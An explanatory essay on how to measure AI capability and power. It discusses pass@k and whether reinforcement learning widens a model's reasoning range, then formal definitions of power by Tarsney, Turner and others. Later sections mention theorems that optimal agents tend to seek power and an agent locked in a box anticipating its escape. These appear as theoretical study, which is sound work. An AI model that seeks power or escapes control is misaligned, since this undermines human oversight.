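In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could complete the games. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, credits Astra with progress both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them.

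Astra cost more than a person, but how much more depends on what we count. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. But most of that fee paid for people's time. The energy that a tester's brain used on one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity, which makes Astra about half a million times as expensive. This second comparison overstates the difference, because OpenAI's prices cover much more than electricity.

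Astra's result shows that an AI can learn some unfamiliar games with less experience than people need. It cannot show that an AI can do something people cannot do at all, because the foundation rejected every game that people failed to complete. The score is also capped at 100%, so an AI that needs a tenth as many actions as people gets the same score as one that needs just as many. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions to distinguish such runs. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

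The fast human-like AI would take exactly as many actions as the person it resembles, so under this measure it would be no more intelligent. Its speed could still help if it used the extra time to think. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, in which the AI could do about five days' worth of thinking. It could plan each move more carefully and perhaps finish in fewer moves. But it would still have to make some moves to learn the rules, because it couldn't work out what a button does in an unfamiliar game without pressing it.

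## Testing whether a system can do more or only does it more reliably

A test score can rise because a person or machine solves problems it could never solve before, or because it fails less often on problems it could already solve. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty in distinguishing these causes in people long before AI researchers did, and they tried to address it by controlling how much time people had.

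A *speed test* measures efficiency. Its questions are easy enough for anyone to answer, but the time limit is too short for anyone to finish, and the score is the number of questions completed. A *power test* comes closer to measuring range. Its questions get harder as the test goes on, there is no time limit, and the score is the number of correct answers. Most real tests mix the two.

In *Ability, motivation, and speed* (1937), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used the idea of a power test to define a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of completing a task in infinite time. For example, suppose someone with no deadline has a 90% chance of solving a level-6 puzzle, 50% at level 8 and 10% at level 10. Their ability is 8, whether they take an hour or a month. Thurstone thought that motivation makes people work faster but does not let them solve harder problems.

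Speed and ability can also vary separately. In *The Factorial Composition and Validity of Differently Speeded Tests (Second Edition)*, Myers (1952) found that scores on a timed figure-classification test depended on two uncorrelated factors, ability and speed. Ability was the better predictor of grades at the Naval Academy, but the test that predicted grades best had a moderate time limit, which about 70% of candidates could meet.

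Researchers can vary the number of attempts a language model gets instead of the time, since no test can last forever. The model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times without getting tired or remembering its earlier attempts.

### Counting success over many attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

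pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The score for a set of problems is the average over all of them. Researchers don't know *p*, so they usually collect *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are correct, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 50%.

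The number of attempts can change which of two models looks better. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest, while model B succeeds 5% of the time on every problem. Model A would probably solve more problems with one attempt at each, but model B would probably solve more with 100 independent attempts at each.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
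|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 14 | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |

Model A is far more reliable on the problems it can solve, but model B can solve more problems if it gets 100 attempts at each. This is useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer. About five of model B's 100 answers would be right, and a user who couldn't check them wouldn't know which. Choosing the most common answer would help only if no single wrong answer came up more often than the right one.

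### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's range?

AI researchers have used pass@k in a long dispute over whether *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Developers used RLVR to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They start with a *base model*, which is trained to predict text. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, let it attempt each one several times, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

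Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The six problem sets ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on some sets and 1,024 on others. They also ran tests on programming and on mathematical questions about images.

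The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models began nearly 30% ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME but also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as they trained it on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from that set and on 500 from a different set, MATH500.

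| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

More training kept raising the model's score with one attempt per problem, but its score with 256 attempts on Omni-MATH kept falling. By the end, it could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems when given 256 attempts at each.

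The paper's results don't uniformly support its claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. After 150 training steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500 with 256 attempts. All six training algorithms the paper compares also beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three beat it on Omni-MATH by less than a point. These differences amount to only a few problems, so the algorithms had little effect in either direction on the range of problems the model could solve.

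Pass@k alone doesn't show whether two models solve the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before the training and 20 after it, including one it had missed before. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely a base model was to write the trained model's solutions. On the only two AIME problems they checked, these solutions were typical of what the base model wrote.

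The measure can detect when a model's range widens. In *distillation*, a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, including some it might never have written itself. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward only what the model already writes. It has taught programs to play Go from scratch, but Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model is unlikely to stumble on a good solution far from what it already tends to write.

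### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can get credit for an answer it reached by bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Base models don't guess at random, but with so many attempts, some of their correct answers may be lucky.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, seven on which fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. They also removed the 12 AIME problems that were easiest to guess and found a similar pattern on the remaining 18. Results were similar in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

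In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*. It counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and so is the *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and used a smaller AI model to check each piece of reasoning several times.

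On the ordinary measure, the base model again caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva includes many physics problems, while the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

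The AI judge makes mistakes, but Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and got similar results whether they required one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. Their findings are also in tension with the earlier study, in which manual checks found sound solutions. But that study examined a smaller model and only a handful of problems, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

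Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that these attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward across all attempts is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.9, while faulty ones average 0.1. Since the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the overall average, correct reasoning becomes more common.

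The argument assumes that the model already reasons correctly on the problem some of the time, so it explains better reliability more easily than an ability to solve a wider range of problems. The base model might also have caught up on the stricter measure with 100,000 attempts instead of 1,024. Still, ordinary pass@k can fail to distinguish a model that often finds a sound proof from one that occasionally writes down the right number.

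### Longer training and lost solutions

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and others, trained a model for much longer. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged that pass@k had also fallen. The team suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of problems and ended before real exploration could begin. AceReason-Nemotron also reported gains in pass@k, at up to 1,024 attempts.

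Longer training alone can't be enough, because the Qwen model's score at 256 attempts fell as its training continued. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the method's training goes to problems that cannot widen the model's range. In a typical set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost exactly 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise that chance, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and lower its chances on other problems.

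Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average score on two difficult problem sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so its 256-attempt score fell.

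Some of those newly solvable problems may have been solved by luck. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. It then has about a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts, even if it has learned nothing in between.

A second experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had just failed on all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With no correct solutions to reward, the training only made the failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else the model might write. Training therefore widened the model's range by steering it away from approaches that didn't work.

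They then developed a training method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. With 256 attempts at each problem in the 2025 AIME, the base model scored 53.3%, a model trained in the standard way scored 46.7%, and one trained with the new method scored 63.3%. There are only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 16, 14 and 19 correct answers. Chen and colleagues also accepted a response if any of its marked answers was right, without checking the reasoning, so the objection about lucky answers applies here too.

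According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the main losses are on problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time. Training may then settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears. The paper proposes a way to prevent these losses, but doesn't claim that the method helps a model find solutions the base model lacked.

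### New abilities from combined skills

Better reliability at single steps can make a long task possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success at each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

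Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial systems of algebra. In one, letters stand for numbers, so B (1) plus C (2) gives D (3). They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, meaning that the trained model succeeded on at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on these problems was 60%. Llama and Gemma also got noticeably worse at some of the single operations they had mastered.

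Wang and colleagues describe this as a new capability, because they consider a model unable to do a task if it fails after exhaustive attempts. But in their own example, that conclusion depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success will probably fail 128 times in a row, yet it has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Judged over a large enough number of attempts, the training only made the model more reliable.

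As tasks get longer, the number of attempts a model needs soon becomes unrealistic. With 20 steps and a 30% chance of success at each, a model would need about 29 billion attempts on average. With a 90% chance at each step, it would need about eight, so a model that is only more reliable at the same steps can realistically do a task that the other can't.

Other researchers have studied whether a model that has learned separate skills can combine them, with mixed results:

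- *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate mathematical skills often produced accuracy above 69% on those skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Success on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of steps, but they remained weak at certain arrangements.
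- *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 73.7%, against 46.4% for one trained on separate problems.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two linked problems to between three and five, but only if the model had already studied examples with two. Without such examples there was no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

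*Select and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 paper by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. What the models practised may explain part of the disagreement. *Select and Improve* trained its models on long chains, where a model that almost never succeeds receives almost no reward, while Wang and colleagues trained on single steps, where success was more common. The problems in *OMEGA* may also have required more than carrying one result into the next step. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) favours training on combined tasks because this also improves the separate skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

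The *Composition-RL* scores are average success rates, so they are better evidence of reliability than of range. Researchers disagree even about what a rise in pass@k shows. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested an existing model with about a billion parameters on school arithmetic, using copies saved at 13 points during training. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. Chen and colleagues treat an increase at 256 attempts as a sign of wider range, but Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge. They looked inside it for signals of mistakes in a chain of reasoning, and these became no clearer during training. This is some evidence that the model's understanding hadn't changed, although a model could learn to solve more problems without getting better at detecting errors.

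The 2026 papers give good reason to think that standard training loses some rare solutions and that better methods can avoid much of this loss. It is less clear how many truly new solutions training adds. Larger models with more varied training might also behave differently from the ones tested. Chen's experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and the largest models that Yue and Wen tested had 32 billion, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

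### When eventual success counts as an ability

A program that picks words at random would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number.

Defining inability as a zero chance of success is especially difficult for language models. A model that can choose any word at each step gives every possible text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, all such models could therefore produce the same texts, namely every text that fits within their length limit. The experiments by Yue and Chen made some texts impossible by excluding the least likely words, but it would be odd for a model's abilities to depend on that setting. Removing the limit on resources also removes the differences we wanted to measure, as it does in the claim that people can carry out any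 computation.

A test also cannot prove that a model will never succeed. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3/128, or about 2.3%, by the usual statistical rule. Wang and colleagues treat a rate below that level as inability, a rate above 12.5% as ability, and anything in between as uncertain.

One could also combine Thurstone's definition with a limit on attempts. A problem would then be within a model's range if the model had at least an even chance of solving it within that limit. The model would need a 50% success rate if allowed one attempt, but only about 0.27% per attempt if allowed 256. Under this definition, better reliability extends a model's range whenever it raises the success rate on a problem past the threshold, and whether it does so depends on the number of attempts allowed.

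Researchers should also compare the success rate with random guessing, as they do when calculating optimisation power. A model that solves an AIME problem on 1% of its attempts needs about 100 attempts on average, while random guessing needs about 1,000. The model is only ten times better than chance, so its success may not reflect much understanding. If a model writes a working 200-character program on 1% of its attempts, luck is much less likely to explain its success. Someone typing at random from a set of 50 characters would need about 10³⁴⁰ attempts to produce any particular program of that length.

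The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone can recognise success. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can let a model try 1,000 times and keep the one proof that works, so a success rate of one in a thousand may be good enough. But a surgical robot cannot repeat an operation 1,000 times on the same patient. With that success rate, it would be unable to do the operation in any sense that matters to the patient. If training raised the rate to 99%, the robot would have gained a new ability, even if it had learned no new movements.

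## Definitions based on the outcomes an agent can bring about

Several researchers have defined power by what an agent could bring about if it chose to. A performance score can miss this ability. If a chess champion loses on purpose, the score records only the defeat, even though the champion could have won. The definition is also closer to the everyday meaning of power. A minister who could close a factory with one phone call has power over its future even without making the call.

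The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a very general definition of this kind in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). To study whether AI agents with unknown goals would tend to seek power, he first had to define what it means for one position to give an agent more power than another.

### Option sets

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a *decision tree*. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, so it gives each outcome a definite probability. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a *lottery*. The agent's *option set* is the set of all lotteries it can get by choosing a strategy.

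Suppose a traveller can take a bus to the airport (an example adapted from Levinstein and Rushing's *Robustness and Resource Control*, 2023). The bus breaks down one time in five. If it does, she can wait for the next one and catch the evening flight, or go home.

| Strategy | Morning flight | Evening flight | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus, and wait if it breaks down | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Take the bus, and go home if it breaks down | 80% | 0% | 20% |
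| Stay at home | 0% | 0% | 100% |

She can also toss a coin to choose a strategy. If heads means taking the bus and waiting, and tails means staying at home, her chances are 40% for the morning flight, 10% for the evening flight and 50% for home. Her option set therefore contains the three lotteries in the table and every mixture of them.

With money for a taxi, she can be sure of catching the morning flight. She can still choose not to spend the money, so her new option set contains everything in the old one and more.

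### Four ways to compare option sets

Under Tarsney's simplest relation, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if its option set contains all the other's lotteries and at least one more. The traveller's taxi money gives her more power in this sense.

*Interiority* is more demanding, because the larger set must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the other two, while a weaker agent can give it only 40%, leaving 30% for each of the other two. Every lottery open to the weaker agent then lies strictly inside the stronger agent's set. The taxi money doesn't meet this condition, because a traveller who wants to stay at home can already do so with certainty, so the money doesn't help her.

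Neither relation can compare an agent that can bring about only outcome 1 with an agent that can bring about either outcome 2 or outcome 3, although the second agent clearly has more choice. *Permuted inclusion* handles such cases by relabelling the outcomes in one agent's set before comparing it with the other's. If we relabel the first agent's outcome 1 as outcome 2, the second agent's set contains the first's, so the second agent has more power. *Permuted interiority* allows the same relabelling before testing for interiority.

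Tarsney then asks which of two positions a *random agent* would choose. This agent gives every outcome a score between 0 and 1 and picks the lottery with the highest expected score. We don't know the scores. They could follow any pattern except giving every outcome the same score, and every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite.

| Relation | When a position gives more power | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
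|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other position's lotteries and more | More likely than not |
| Interiority | It extends the other position's set in every direction | Certain, apart from cases with probability zero |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling | At least as likely as not |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling | More likely than not |

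Under interiority, the agent can take its favorite lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The improved lottery is still in the larger set, so the larger set is better whatever the agent's goal. Under inclusion, the larger set can't be worse, because the agent can still pick the same lottery. Each extra lottery is also the best choice for some possible goals, so the random agent is more likely than not to prefer the larger set.

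Permuted inclusion can make no difference to the agent's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, one that prefers 2 to 1 goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lottery from going down helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

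Tarsney uses these relations to explain why some things are useful for many purposes. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, while a surviving agent usually has many, including that one, which it can get by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink an option set, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may extend the set in every direction, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

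Another philosopher, Gallow, had objected that the claim that power is useful is trivial if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when gaining power has a cost, because they imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of interiority. The more serious limitation is that inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, since real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

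None of the four relations measures power over other people. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where each person would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each person has *absolute power* over the pizza, meaning they can bring about any outcome with certainty, but no one in the group dominates anyone else.

### Why no relation ranks every pair

It would be convenient to have a number for every position, so that any two could be compared. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can always predict what a random agent would choose. His proof uses a pair of positions that we can call Veto and Boost. With three outcomes, they work like this:

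- In Veto, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other two get a 50% chance each.
- In Boost, the agent raises one outcome of its choice to 60%, and the other two get 20% each.

An agent that is easy to please might give two outcomes a score of 1 and the third a score of 0. It prefers Veto, where it can avoid the bad outcome with certainty, to Boost, where that outcome would still have a 20% chance. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a score of 1 and the others 0. It prefers Boost, which offers a 60% chance of the good outcome instead of 50%. Nearly all random agents will therefore choose Veto if nearly all are easy to please, and Boost if nearly all are hard to please. Our assumptions allow either case, so no ranking of the two positions can be right for both.

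We can still rank them with a single number, but only by favouring some goals over others. Tarsney considers averaging the highest probability the agent can give to each *event*, meaning each set of outcomes. Veto scores about 0.69 on this measure and Boost 0.65. If we average over single outcomes instead, Boost scores 0.6 and Veto 0.5. Averaging over events gives more credit for being able to avoid outcomes, because the events include sets such as "anything except outcome 3", which an easily pleased agent might care about.

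Even if we know everything two agents can do, we may therefore have no neutral way to say which is more powerful. An AI that is very good at preventing disasters and a person who is very good at producing one particular success would be as hard to compare as Veto and Boost.

### Turner's average over goals

We can get a complete ranking by assuming how likely each goal is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as a perfect decision-maker's average success over a range of possible goals.

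They model the world as a finite number of states. At each step, the agent is in one state, collects the reward attached to it, and chooses an action that moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a number γ between 0 and 1. V*(*s*, γ) is the highest total that the agent can expect if it starts from state *s* and makes the best possible choices. Then

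POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

The average is over randomly chosen goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front converts total reward into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an agent can never leave a room that gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and γ is 0.9. Its total reward is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 6. Subtracting the initial 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average for a trapped agent is therefore 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms will choose the better one, so its average is 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1.

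| Where the agent can go | POWER when γ is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| It must stay in one room | 0.50 |
| It can stay, or visit a second room and come straight back | 0.59 |
| It can settle in either of two rooms | 0.67 |
| It can settle in any of three rooms | 0.75 |

These figures depend on the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal rewarded only being shut down, an agent that was already shut down would have the most POWER. They prove that for most ways of distributing goals, having more options of the right kind gives more POWER, and they argue that perfect decision-makers tend to seek it. The significance of such theorems is disputed. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that they do not strongly support worries about an AI catastrophe. POWER is a usable measure whether or not Thorstad is right.

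The bigger problem for comparing AI with people is that V* assumes perfect choices. A beginner and a grandmaster who face the same chess position have the same POWER, because the same winning moves are available to both. POWER can measure differences in opportunity, such as those between a prisoner and a free person, or between an AI with internet access and one without it. But an AI and a person with the same opportunities have the same POWER, however much they differ in skill.

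### Adding the agent's skill

Turner describes this problem himself in *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a talk posted under his LessWrong name, TurnTrout. He imagines someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. By the original definition, this person may still have a lot of power. Flashing lights can trigger epileptic seizures, so some series of twitches may also incapacitate anyone watching. A perfect decision-maker would start with those twitches and then pursue its goals, but a real person has no way of discovering them.

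He fixes this by replacing the perfect decision-maker with a particular learning algorithm, such as one with roughly human ability. The algorithm receives a history of observations and a goal, and produces a plan. Power is the average success of its plans over many goals. The person facing the soldiers now has little power, because a human-level algorithm would not find the twitches. A beginner also has less power than a grandmaster at the same chessboard.

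Daniel Filan, an audience member, observed that a program trained to play an Atari game may have no separate goal that we could replace, so it is unclear how to test it on many goals. TurnTrout accepted this, but thought that treating people as algorithms with replaceable goals was still a useful simplification. Ben Pace, also in the audience, asked how to decide which plans an agent could find. TurnTrout suggested limiting its observations or stopping its search after a certain time, but admitted that he had no clean answer. With a time limit, an AI that thinks faster would have more power because it could search further before the cut-off.

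Rob Miles asked whether an agent locked in a box already has the power it would have outside if it can think of a plan to get out. TurnTrout called this "the big issue" with defining power by optimal value. An agent that already expects to escape gains no power, by its own estimate, when it does. Its estimate rises only if something surprises it, such as somebody letting it out when it thought escape was too hard. Bostrom's direct and indirect reach differ in the same way, since an agent with a plan to build a better mind already has some of that mind's power.

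### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a measure for people rather than ideal agents. They propose building AI systems that try to increase human power without guessing what any particular person wants, so they need to calculate how much power a person has. They call their measure *ICCEA power*, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. It is

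W = log₂ Σ V(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal *g*, which is a set of situations the person might want to reach. V(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach *g*, given their knowledge, their ability to choose well and what others are likely to do. The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. If the person can reach any of eight goals with certainty, W is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, whatever the value of ζ. Each extra bit doubles the effective number of goals within reach.

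Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 to favour reliability. If ζ were 1, a choice between two certain outcomes would give a sum of 2. A choice between two coin tosses, which together have four different outcomes, would also give 2, because each outcome has a 50% chance at best. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes still give 2, or 1 bit of power, but the coin tosses give 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits. W can also be negative. If eight outcomes each have a one-in-eight chance whatever the person does, the sum is 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, or −3 bits.

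In this model, people sometimes act from habit and sometimes choose imperfectly. They also assume the worst about any action the AI has not ruled out. An AI can therefore give someone more power by labelling its buttons and committing itself to do what is written on them, even if the buttons work exactly as before.

Because people make mistakes, more options can leave them with less power. Suppose each option leads to a different goal and a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one.

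| Number of options | Chance of picking the right one | Power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

The best number in this case is about 19. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced an older measure, *empowerment*, in 2005. It is based on how much information a person's actions could carry about what happens next. According to Heitzig and Potham, an AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, because the measure doesn't account for human error.

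They tested their objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a robot and a human from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a program can use the measure in a very simple world, but calculating anyone's power to achieve real goals would require a reliable model of the world and of that person's behaviour.

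Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the same basic formula but justify it better. In the earlier paper they described the choice of a logarithm as somewhat arbitrary, but here they start from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For example, adding a goal that somebody has no chance of reaching should not change their power, and delaying everything equally should not change which of two situations gives more power. Power over two independent situations should add up, and power should rise when some probability of success moves from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one. Heitzig and Potham prove that meeting all the conditions requires a logarithm and an exponent above 1. They recommend an exponent of 2, partly because complete control then scores as far above zero as being at the mercy of chance scores below it.

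The newer paper also has the user supply the model of human behaviour, and moves an example to an appendix. It explicitly describes the chance of reaching a goal as a discounted probability, so a distant goal counts for less than a nearby one that is equally certain. It requires at least one possible goal to cover every situation. The person has always already reached that goal, so their power can't fall below zero. The paper drops this requirement when it argues for an exponent of 2.

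Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that any measure based on counting has a weakness, because the total depends on how finely we divide the goals. If one analyst lists "play music" as a single goal and another lists a thousand separate melodies, a pianist will have far more power on the second list. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to list, but the total still depends on how someone divides the world into states.

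Both papers also describe how an AI that is trying to help people could gain power that they don't. If it does research and reports everything it finds, some results may be useful only to the AI because people can't understand them. Under this measure, a discovery that someone can't understand adds nothing directly to their power, even if they have the full text.

### Keeping a goal within reach

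Turner's measure holds the agent's circumstances fixed and varies its goals. Levinstein and Rushing suggest doing the opposite, and they call the ability to achieve a given goal in varying circumstances *goal robust power*. In their version of the airport example, two people are on the same bus, and only one has money for a taxi. Both will reach the airport if the bus runs normally, but the one with the money has more power because that person could still get there if the bus broke down. A chess player who controls the centre of the board also has goal robust power, because the position will be useful against many replies that the player can't yet foresee.

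They distinguish it from control over resources that people value. The President of the United States controls more of these resources than anyone else, but being President would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Robustness also depends on an agent's other abilities. Having a car makes you more likely to get to work on time only if you can drive.

Levinstein and Rushing don't give a formula, but their idea shows that an average can hide an AI's failure in particular conditions. They mention that an AI might depend on electricity and the internet. Such an AI could be much better than people at some task for years and then be useless in a long power cut, when a person with hand tools could carry on. Whether we call it more powerful at that task would depend on how likely a power cut is and how bad it would be to fail during one.

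### Two agents under every measure

An example shows how much these definitions can differ. Agent A can aim for outcome 1 or outcome 2 and get the one it aims for with probability 0.9. If it fails, it gets the other. It can never bring about outcome 3. Agent B can aim for any of the three and get it with probability 0.5. If it fails, the other two are equally likely.

| Measure | A | B | More powerful |
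|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes within reach | 2 | 3 | B |
| Average chance of a chosen outcome | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Inclusion and Tarsney's three other relations | – | – | Not ranked |
| Average over all events | 0.70 | 0.59 | A |
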